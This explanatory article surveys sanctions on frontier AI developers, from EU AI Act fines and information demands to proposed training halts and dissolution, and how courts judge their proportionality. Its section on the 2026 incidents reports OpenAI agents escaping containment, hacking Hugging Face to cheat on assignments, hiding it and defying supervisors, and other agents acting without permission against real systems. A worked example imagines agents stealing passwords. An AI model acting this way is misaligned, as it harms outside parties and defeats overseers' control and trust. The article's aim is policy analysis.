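# Enforcement powers over AI developers, from suspended training to forced asset sales, and whether they are proportionate

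## The proposed sanctions on AI developers and where they come from

Enforcement powers over AI developers are the orders and penalties that states can or might one day use against companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. The mildest are demands for documents, instructions to fix a fault, and fines. The more severe ones are orders to stop training a model, loss of a licence, dismissal or prosecution of staff, forced sale of assets, winding-up of the company, and a state takeover. European Union law already includes the mildest powers, but much of the rest exists only in unpassed bills and campaigners' writings. All of these powers raise the legal question of proportionality, which is whether a measure serves a legitimate aim, whether a gentler one would work, and whether its harms outweigh its benefits.

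### Where a regulator can step in

The companies at issue are frontier developers, the small group that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They start with a training run, a single computation that takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months and produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Staff then test the model inside the company and use it on the company's own code and research. Release comes last, and can mean selling access over the internet while keeping the weights private, or publishing the weights for anyone to download.

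A regulator could intervene at any of these points, but its leverage would vary greatly. Before training, it can require a licence. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of governance ideas, describes licences for whole organisations or for specific training runs. During a run, it can order a halt, which wastes expensive chip time but leaves no finished model. Between training and release, it can test the model and refuse approval. After release, it can order the firm to withdraw the model, which works fairly well while the weights remain on the firm's own servers but hardly at all once outsiders have copied them.

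Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier statutes should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or their uses. What a statute regulates affects which sanctions are possible, since a model can be deleted or pulled from sale, but revoking a charter requires a company and a prison sentence requires a person.

Whether a sanction is proportionate depends on its purpose as much as its timing. A regulator that halts a training run because the model might prove uncontrollable is trying to prevent harm, and the developer may have done nothing wrong. An order to repair weak security is corrective and should lapse once the firm has made the repair. A prison sentence is punishment, which requires proof of fault. The same order can look reasonable for one of these purposes and absurd for another, as jailing an engineer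 would if it were done as a precaution.

Existing AI rules mostly operate after the event. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found 127 prohibitions bearing on general-purpose AI. Ninety forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Testers can look for a forbidden capability before release, but a forbidden use can be detected only after it happens, if at all. For 56 percent of the prohibitions, the drafters did not specify who would detect a breach, and even a large penalty will deter little if nobody is looking for breaches.

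### The list in *A Narrow Path*

The fullest published list of sanctions comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities generally. Its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes measures to stop anyone from building such a system for twenty years, while governments set up international institutions and scientists learn how to keep powerful AI under control. National regulators, independent of political decision-making, would enforce these measures. They could shut down a training run or an entire project, revoke licences permanently, fire teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

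The sanctions have different triggers, and an emergency is enough for a shutdown. *A Narrow Path* would let regulators call on the developer, or the company that supplies its computing power, to switch the model off. One reader of the plan's announcement objected that a shutdown would be very costly for either company, which might be slow to act. The reader proposed giving the regulator the switch instead and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

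For loss of licences and prosecution, the trigger appears in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for governments that also sketches a licence scheme. A developer that breaks any of four prohibitions can lose its licences, see its systems deleted and face criminal charges. The forbidden things are:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks;
- AI without a safety case, meaning a robust argument for why it will not use its dangerous capabilities;
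- AI able to escape its designated environment;
- AI that improves or develops other AI.

The prohibitions would apply even to developers of models too small to fall under the licence scheme. Separately, an AI Safety Board could order developers to shut down models or applications. The brief does not propose dismissing staff or dissolving companies, perhaps because legislators would be least likely to accept those powers.

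These triggers are broad. In the discussion under the announcement of *A Narrow Path*, one critic thought the ban on AI improving AI would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. The team behind the plan replied that the ban covers only "found systems", which emerge from mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write by hand. But a commenter pointed out that this description seems to fit ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The clause on escape is also broad, since it can forbid access to outside networks even where someone has authorised it, if the regulator judges the scope unsafe. The heaviest penalties seem disproportionate for breaches this easy to commit, unless the regulator has tried milder measures first.

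### The enforcement pyramid

The core of the standard theory of regulatory escalation is that regulators should try milder measures first. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite drew enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator explains the rule and tries to persuade the firm to follow it. A firm that ignores this gets a warning letter, then a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of its licence and, at the tip, permanent revocation. The regulator moves up the pyramid when the firm defies it and back down when the firm cooperates.

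Why not threaten revocation from the start? A little arithmetic helps. Suppose a breach is worth *G* to the firm, the regulator detects it with probability *p*, and, having detected it, really does impose a sanction costing *S* with probability *q*. A firm that counts only money will comply when

*p* × *q* × *S* > *G*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a breach is worth $100 million to a firm and has an even chance of being detected. A $1 billion sanction deters the firm if the regulator would follow through more than one time in five. A sanction that ruins the firm, at a cost of $10 billion, needs a follow-through rate of only one in fifty. But the follow-through rate, *q*, depends on the size of the sanction, *S*. If managers are sure that no government would close a major company over a late report, *q* is close to zero and the threat does not deter them. The intermediate steps give the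 regulator penalties it would actually use. Ayres and Braithwaite still want a severe sanction at the top of the pyramid, because they think persuasion works better when the firm knows such a sanction could follow.

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI to the financial institutions it supervises. The guidance is formally soft law, but according to an expert review reported by Schwab and colleagues, it operates as hard law because an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence. Judging how well this kind of threat works in practice requires evidence from other industries.

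Read as a pyramid, the powers in *A Narrow Path* are nearly all tip.

### The 2026 incidents and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

ControlAI drew up its plan before the events that made such powers a topic in Congress. In 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that agents in its tests had acted without permission against real people and live systems, and two frontier developers reported similar episodes of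 their own. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute alone counted nineteen such episodes in ten evaluation runs.

All of this happened in testing. A regulator whose powers began at release would have had nothing to act on, which is a fair argument for extending those powers to internal use and training. It is also a reason for care, because under ControlAI's prohibition on escape, a developer could lose its licence over what its own safety exercise had revealed, which gives firms a reason to test less. Indian policymakers seem to have had a similar worry about reporting. Schwab and colleagues found that India's guidelines deliberately free reports to a national AI incident database from any threat of penalty.

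Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. He unveiled the bill on 23 September with his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders's office adds that the agency would also monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which would include training and internal use.

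A person who violates or circumvents the bans, or tries to, faces up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company faces the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar do not define that phrase in their summary, but in American usage it normally means dissolving a company by revoking its charter.

How often anyone would face these penalties depends on how superintelligence is defined. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, defines it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' summary requires only that a system "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or be easy to modify so that it does. A prosecutor could plausibly argue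 that some models already on sale meet that test.

According to Fortune, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. A rival bill from the same month, the Stop Rogue AI Act from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines on the safe deployment of agents, Common Dreams reported.

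### Which sanctions exist and which are proposals

Some of the proposals between those two bills come from the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on American aviation safety, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this difference as central. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes binding government standards, penalties and a residual government power to issue emergency orders, subject to prompt court review.

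State ownership has also reached Congress as a tax proposal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes a separate Sanders bill, from June, that would impose a 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual gross receipts of at least $200 million. The bill belongs beside the sanctions because it would change who owns these companies, although a company would owe the tax even if it had broken no rule.

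The table gives the status of each measure in December 2026, counting only those written for AI.

| Sanction | Status | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | In force somewhere | EU AI Act |
| Corrective order | In force somewhere | EU AI Act |
| Fine | In force somewhere | EU AI Act |
| Withdrawal or recall of a released model | In force somewhere | EU AI Act |
| Refusal of approval before release | Proposed in a bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Fortune) |
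| Halt to training | Proposed in a bill | A general pause (Sanders and Casar); orders against single runs (*A Narrow Path*) |
| Removal of capabilities or destruction of a model | Proposed in a bill | Sanders and Casar |
| Prosecution of individuals | Proposed in a bill | Sanders and Casar |
| Dissolution | Proposed in a bill | The "corporate death penalty" (Sanders and Casar) |
| Public ownership | Proposed in a bill | Stock tax, with no breach required (Reason) |
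| Emergency order | Proposed by campaigners or scholars | ARI |
| Licence revocation | Proposed by campaigners or scholars | ControlAI |
| Dismissal of staff | Proposed by campaigners or scholars | *A Narrow Path* |
| Forced sale of assets | Proposed by campaigners or scholars | Auction after dissolution (*A Narrow Path*) |

General law goes further than the table suggests. Courts can already order asset sales under competition law and wind up companies under company law. For the United States, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the legal research group LawAI, identifies several statutes that might already apply to frontier developers. The more promising options include the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers and consumer protection law. According to the memorandum, however, robust oversight would almost certainly need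 new legislation.

Every entry in force comes from the European Union, and the survey by Schwab and colleagues suggests how unusual the EU is. It identified 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI across twenty jurisdictions. Thirty-one of these exist specifically for AI, and only four of the 31 have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill. Of the nine bodies that the researchers class as dedicated AI regulators, five have no enforcement powers. One of the five is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models that companies choose to submit but cannot compel a company to change a model, whatever the results.

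Nearly half of the 144 bodies have enforcement powers, but these are mostly older ministries and sector regulators. They can act against banks, broadcasters or online platforms but have little authority over the firms that train models. The researchers coded powers as they appear in legal texts, so a body with legal authority but no staff would still count as having enforcement powers.

The survey leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models, which limits what it can show about the harsher sanctions. The governments it covers must, in the researchers' words, govern models made by companies they "cannot license or tax". Such a government can fine a foreign developer or shut it out of the local market, but it cannot dissolve a company chartered in Delaware or put its laboratories under state control. In practice, only the United States and China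 could impose the harshest sanctions on most leading developers.

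## How courts judge whether a sanction is proportionate

A developer that has plainly broken a rule can still win in court by showing that the regulator's response went too far. European judges test such a claim in four steps, and the state has to satisfy them at every one:

1. The measure pursues a legitimate aim, important enough to justify limiting someone's rights.
2. It is suitable, meaning that it can actually contribute to the aim. British judges call this a rational connection.
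3. It is necessary, because no milder measure would work equally well.
4. Its burden does not outweigh its benefit. Only the benefit of this particular measure counts, not the importance of the aim in general.

Preventing a catastrophe is about as important an aim as a government can have, but at the last step of the proportionality test, the only benefit a court counts is the part of the risk that the regulator's order removes.

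The wording of the necessity step can decide a case. Suppose that halting a training run would cost the developer $300 million and remove 95 percent of some risk, while letting it continue under resident inspectors would cost $30 million and remove 90 percent. If a milder measure must work equally well to rule out the halt, the halt passes, because inspectors are slightly less effective. British judges ask instead whether a milder measure could have been used without unacceptably compromising the aim, and under that test the halt might fail. Even if it passes, the court must then weigh burden against benefit, and the regulator must explain why removing a further 5 percent of the original risk is worth $270 million. The answer depends on how bad the harm could be, which is much harder to estimate than the developer's losses.

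### The rights at stake

Judges apply this test when a measure limits a protected right. Companies hold several such rights, which in the EU come from the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, which covers any economic or commercial activity, freedom of contract and free competition, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Article 17's impact on freedom to conduct a business* (2021). A halt to training or the loss of a licence directly limits that freedom.

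Article 17 protects property. The state may take someone's possessions only in the public interest, under conditions laid down by law, and "subject to fair compensation being paid in good time for their loss". The test for regulating how owners use their property is easier to meet, since the state may do so as far as the general interest requires. Stanley's *Defining possession in the European Court of Justice* points out that a broad reading of this right would leave almost every kind of business regulation open to challenge.

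Article 49(3) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids penalties that are disproportionate to the criminal offence. EU judges consider a penalty's nature and severity as well as its official label, so a very large administrative fine can count as criminal. Article 52(1) covers limits on Charter rights in general. Any limit must have a basis in law, respect the "essence" of the right, and be proportionate.

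The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, also covers countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom. Article 1 of its first protocol entitles every "natural or legal person", including companies, to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions.

Business freedom is among the weaker of these rights. In *Sky Osterreich v ORF* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) upheld a rule that let broadcasters show short news extracts from major events even when a competitor had bought exclusive rights. Sky, the rights holder, could charge no more than the cost of providing access. The court put the public's access to information ahead of Sky's freedom of contract. It also rejected Sky's property claim, because Sky had bought its rights in August 2009, twenty months after the legislation came into force. A developer that began a training run after a statute had authorised halts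 would probably lose a similar claim. The CJEU (2026) has since applied Articles 16 and 52(1) to an independent authority's powers over online services, in a dispute about payments to press publishers.

### Bank Mellat and the British financial market

In October 2009 the UK Treasury ordered everyone in the British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank which it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The order took effect immediately but would have lapsed after 28 days without Parliament's approval. The bank could still trade elsewhere. The nearest equivalent for a frontier developer would be an order barring every business in a major market from buying access to its models.

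Bank Mellat lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal, then won by five votes to four in the UK Supreme Court (*Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)*, 2013).

The order failed on suitability, not on its aim of hindering Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Lord Sumption, who gave the lead judgment, and the four judges who agreed with him accepted that an Iranian bank might end up helping to finance nuclear procurement. But this risk was inherent in banking, and comparable banks with the same access to British markets posed it just as much. The Treasury had not explained why it had singled out Bank Mellat. The justification it gave in court also differed from the one ministers had given Parliament, and was partly inconsistent with it.

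The same flaw counted against the order when the majority weighed its burden against its benefit. They thought the harm to Bank Mellat was out of proportion to anything that excluding this one bank could be expected to achieve. Whether the order was necessary mattered less, because a milder order against the same bank would have been just as arbitrary.

The four dissenters reached the opposite result because they deferred more to the Treasury. They thought that ministers dealing with nuclear proliferation were entitled to wide discretion, that there were good reasons for leaving the other Iranian banks alone, and that the change in the government's explanation was not decisive. The court also held, by a different majority of six to three, that the Treasury should have let the bank make its case before issuing the order.

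An AI regulator could easily make the Treasury's mistake. If it halts one company's training run because large runs are dangerous, the company will point out that its competitors' runs are just as large. The regulator needs a reason that applies to this developer and not to its competitors, and it should give the same reason to the legislature, the company and the court.

### How much judges defer to the government

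Bank Mellat is still the leading British authority. The law firm Dechert reports in *UK Supreme Court Sets a High Bar for Challenges to Sanctions Designations* that the judges unanimously agreed in 2025 that Bank Mellat sets the correct test. They then applied the test much more generously to the government.

In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court ruled on sanctions imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ministers had frozen the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen whom they linked to the Russian elite, and had detained someone else's yacht, the Phi, in London. Neither measure required the owner to have committed an offence. The court upheld the yacht's detention unanimously and the asset freeze by four to one.

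On suitability, the majority required only a plausible contribution to the aim. Ministers did not have to show that either measure would affect the war by itself, because the court considered the cumulative effect of all the sanctions. This differs greatly from the treatment of the Treasury's order in 2013. On necessity, REDRESS's *UK Supreme Court Ruling Affirms Government’s Sanctions Regime*, a summary by a human rights charity, records that the challengers had proposed no workable alternative with the same effect. A developer contesting necessity should therefore propose a specific alternative.

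At the final balancing stage, the majority accepted that the freeze had been severe and drastic for Shvidler's family. But a licensing scheme let the family pay for their core needs, and the majority thought that sanctions often have to be severe and open-ended to work. Similar exceptions could help a regulator defend a halt to training, for instance by letting staff continue safety tests on the model.

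Lord Leggatt, the lone dissenter, found no rational connection between freezing Shvidler's money and the war. He also rejected the idea that ministers are better placed than judges to decide whether their own treatment of an individual is fair. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) calls the dissent powerful and compares it to Lord Atkin's in Liversidge v Anderson, a wartime case about detention without trial. Lord Atkin had accused his colleagues of excessive deference.

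A government that halted a training run on grounds of national security would certainly cite Shvidler, but it could not rely on the same deference in every AI case. The majority said the respect due to ministers depends on the importance of the right, the degree of interference and how well placed the courts are to judge. Judges know less than ministers about what might influence the Russian president, but they are much better placed to decide whether a fine for a late report is too large.

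### The American substitutes

American courts have no general proportionality test. If a law burdens speech or another strongly protected right, judges may ask whether a narrower rule would have achieved the same goal, but they usually require only that ordinary business regulation be rational. A company that considers a sanction too harsh must challenge it under one of several more specific doctrines.

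The closest substitute is the Excessive Fines Clause of the Eighth Amendment. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without filing the report the law required for sums above $10,000. The money was lawfully his, and he could have legally taken it abroad if he had reported it. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government could not keep all of it, because the forfeiture was "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. This standard is looser than the European one, since a court does not consider whether a smaller penalty would have deterred just as well, and a somewhat disproportionate penalty can still stand.

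In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Excessive Fines Clause binds the states as well as the federal government. Indiana had seized Tyson Timbs's Land Rover, worth about $42,000, after a drug conviction for which the maximum fine was $10,000. The Court did not decide whether the seizure was excessive. It sent the case back so that Timbs could argue the point in Indiana, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court bolsters the right of owners to fight police seizures* (2019).

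Owners can lose their property even when the offence looks small. In *Jouppi v. State* (2025), the Alaska Supreme Court applied the Bajakajian factors and let the state take a pilot's airplane over a passenger's beer bound for a village that bans alcohol. The court considered the harm the offence causes, which is considerable in remote Alaskan villages. An AI regulator would make a similar argument about secrecy, since failing to report an incident may look like a paperwork offence if the purpose of the report is ignored.

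The clause has two gaps that matter for AI companies. The U.S. Supreme Court left open in 1989 whether it protects corporations at all, and it applies only to punishment. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the Court restated that taking property can count as a fine if it serves "in part to punish". A Michigan county had auctioned a family's home, assessed at $194,400, for $76,008 to collect $2,241.93 in unpaid tax. The family was entitled to the surplus from the auction, but the justices rejected its claim that the clause required the county to pay the home's full market value. A regulator that halts a training run purely as a precaution is not punishing anyone, so the developer could hardly use the clause against it, however much the halt cost.

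A second doctrine limits punitive damages, the extra sums that juries award in private lawsuits to punish a defendant. In BMW of North America v. Gore (1996), the carmaker had repainted a new car and sold it without telling the buyer. An Alabama jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. The Supreme Court held that the reduced award was still so excessive that it violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. It gave three guideposts: how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual harm, and what civil or criminal penalties the law sets for similar misconduct. The doctrine does not limit a regulator's orders, but the last guidepost gives legislators some influence over private suits. If a statute sets only a small fine for concealing an AI incident, a developer can cite that figure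 when asking a court to reduce a jury's award.

The main protection against most federal agency orders is the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges check that the agency considered the relevant facts and gave a reasoned explanation, but they rarely second-guess the choice of penalty. In Butz v. Glover Livestock Commission (1973), the Supreme Court restored a livestock dealer's 20-day suspension for giving false weights, after an appeals court had struck it out as too harsh. It added that a sanction within an agency's authority does not become invalid merely because others received a milder one, so Bank Mellat's best argument would have been much weaker in a US court.

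### One breach and three responses

A specific breach makes the European test easier to judge. Suppose a frontier developer with annual revenue of $10 billion is one month into a six-month training run. In an internal test, agents running on an early version of the model break out of their test environment and take passwords from the company's systems. The law requires the company to report the incident to the regulator within days, but managers keep it secret and continue the run. A month later, an employee tells the regulator. Nobody outside the company is known to have been harmed.

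The regulator considers a fine of $300 million, a 30-day halt to the run, and dissolution of the company.

The fine is the easiest sanction to defend. Deterring concealment is a legitimate aim, and fines are a suitable way to pursue it. They would be much less suitable if the regulator said its aim was to make the current run safe, because the developer could pay and carry on training. On necessity, the developer would argue that a smaller fine would have been enough. But if it stood to gain $100 million by hiding the incident and had an even chance of being caught, any fine below $200 million would have left concealment profitable on average.

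The fine is most open to challenge when the court weighs burden against benefit, and the main issue would be the amount. The deterrence calculation sets a minimum fine but no maximum. If the chance of detection had been one in fifty, the same calculation would justify a fine of more than $5 billion, half of the company's annual revenue, for a breach that apparently harmed no one outside the company. A European court could well reject that amount as too severe for the offence, even if no smaller fine would deter. The regulator would probably win if the fine were $300 million, or 3 percent of revenue, for deliberate concealment.

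The halt aims instead to prevent harm while someone finds out what went wrong. To be suitable, it has to cover the danger. An order that stops the training but lets staff keep using the early version would leave the same agents running. The developer might also use Bank Mellat's argument and say that its competitors' models could break out too. The regulator has a good answer, because as far as it knows, no other developer has concealed an incident.

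The halt is most open to challenge on necessity. The developer could offer to cut the agents off from its internal network, stop using the early version and let inspectors watch the rest of the run. It could also ask why the halt should last 30 days if outside testers might finish in ten. The regulator would reply that it cannot rely on safeguards run by managers who have just deceived it. That is a sufficient answer to a promise of more careful reporting, but not to the offer of inspection, because inspectors with direct access to the systems would not have to take the managers' word. To win, the regulator would need evidence that inspectors could not investigate properly, or contain the danger, while training continued. An order that ended as soon as the tests were complete would be easier to defend than one for a fixed period.

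Dissolution would be hard to justify even on suitability. The weights would still exist unless someone deleted them, and the engineers would find other jobs, possibly with a less careful company. But the case for dissolution is again weakest on necessity, where the developer's argument is far stronger than it was against the halt. The regulator has not yet tried a fine, a halt or the removal of the managers who hid the incident. Unless it can show that all of these would fail, it should lose at this step, before the judges weigh the losses to employees, customers and shareholders who knew nothing about the concealment.

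The developer's lawyers might also argue that dissolution destroys the essence of the company's freedom to do business, so no benefit could justify it under Article 52(1). That argument is probably too broad, because it would also rule out winding up companies under ordinary company law, which European courts already do. The regulator would have a stronger case if the same managers hid another incident after a fine and a halt, because it could then show that milder measures had failed. The court would still have to decide whether ending the company was worth the harm to everyone else.

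## Information demands, corrective orders and fines

A fine of 3 percent of revenue, as in that example, is also the maximum under the EU's AI Act for a large company that supplies general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to impose such fines since 2 August 2026, when it also gained the power to demand information, test a model, and ask a company to fix a model or take it off the market. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, handles most of this enforcement.

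The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes two levels of duty that these powers enforce. Every provider (a company that puts a model on the EU market) must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

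Only the Commission can enforce these duties, but others can prompt it to act. National authorities can ask it to use its powers, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. A panel of independent scientists can also issue an alert, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to respond.

### Requests for information and access to the model

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the rules on information requests. The Commission can ask for the documentation a provider must already keep, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider's lawyers may reply, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. Refusing a request is itself grounds for a fine, as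 Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can therefore fine a company for withholding information without proving that its model is dangerous.

If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows testing to investigate systemic risks, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. The office must first consult the AI Board, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. Before demanding access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

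The Act mentions access through a programming interface or to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural law, goes much further by letting the Commission ask for the model weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company can't learn the tests and train the model to pass them.

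A request for documents is rarely disproportionate, because it costs little and exposes nothing to the public. Access to weights is harder to justify, because anyone who copies them has the whole model. The regulation requires access to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and outside experts must maintain security protocols and declare any interests. A provider could still argue that evaluators should work on its servers instead of taking a copy, since this would usually serve the purpose just as well with less risk of theft. This arrangement would appeal less to the provider if the logs were switched off, because it would then be less likely to notice a leak.

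### Corrective orders

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with the basic duties on documentation, copyright and EU representation. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Finally, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a provider that does not comply can be fined.

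Article 93's clause on ordinary compliance does not cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. So if a frontier developer has assessed its risks badly, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model before it can request mitigation. It can fine the developer for the bad assessment without an evaluation, but the fine would not itself make the model safer. Article 93 sets no comparable condition for restricting or recalling a model, although harsher measures would normally need stronger evidence. A court would probably require that evidence under the proportionality test.

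A provider of a systemic-risk model can avoid a formal request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This process resembles the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid.

Older product-safety law gives some protection to a provider facing a corrective measure. According to a recital of the Act (Springlex, 2024, an online copy of EU legislation), providers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 where the Act's own rights fall short. That article entitles a company to be told the exact grounds for the measure and normally to have at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent.

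In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and these can include keeping a model off the market entirely. The Commission must first find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It must also make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

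This emergency power may be open to legal challenge. The Act authorised the regulation to set out arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that could lead to a fine, and Article 93 does not mention interim measures. A company could argue that the Commission has given itself a power the legislature never granted. The Commission's best reply is probably that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and the regulation only adds a faster procedure.

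### How the Commission imposes a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros, so below that size the fixed sum applies. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

- breaking the relevant rules of the Act;
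- ignoring a request for information, or answering it misleadingly;
- failing to carry out a corrective measure;
- refusing access for an evaluation.

It must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, along with proportionality and any commitments the provider has made.

The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings before fining it. The company then has at least 21 days to respond in writing. The draft had allowed only 14, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The response can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes. The company receives the documents cited in the findings with business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file, provided they do not share it with the company.

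The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, plus any time the case spends in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a company that appeals risks a larger one. American courts review an agency's choice of penalty much less fully.

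### Whether the Act reaches a model in training

The Act probably does not apply to a model that exists only as an unfinished training run. The Future of Life Institute explains that the rules cover providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which it may know before training starts. The Commission would then know about the run, but the notice does not give it the power to stop the training.

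Whether the Act covers internal use is less clear. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A frontier developer that uses an unreleased model to write its own code might therefore fall under the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The developer could still argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU because only its staff in California use the model.

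The other obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. The 2026 incidents are hard to classify because OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in a sealed test, which sounds exempt, but they attacked real companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the powers extend.

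The Commission may be able to get around the exemption, because many developers that test unreleased models also sell other models in Europe. If a company's internal tests reveal poor risk assessment, the same flaw may affect models it already sells. The Commission could investigate those models without claiming authority over the tests. It could also use interim measures to delay a release if it had evidence of a breach, but the developer could still continue training.

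### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has so far used only its power to request information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. More than thirty providers received requests, some about security and others about copyright and training data, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions.

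OpenAI and Anthropic then became the first major cases. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin, the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The new requests also covered whether any victims were based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

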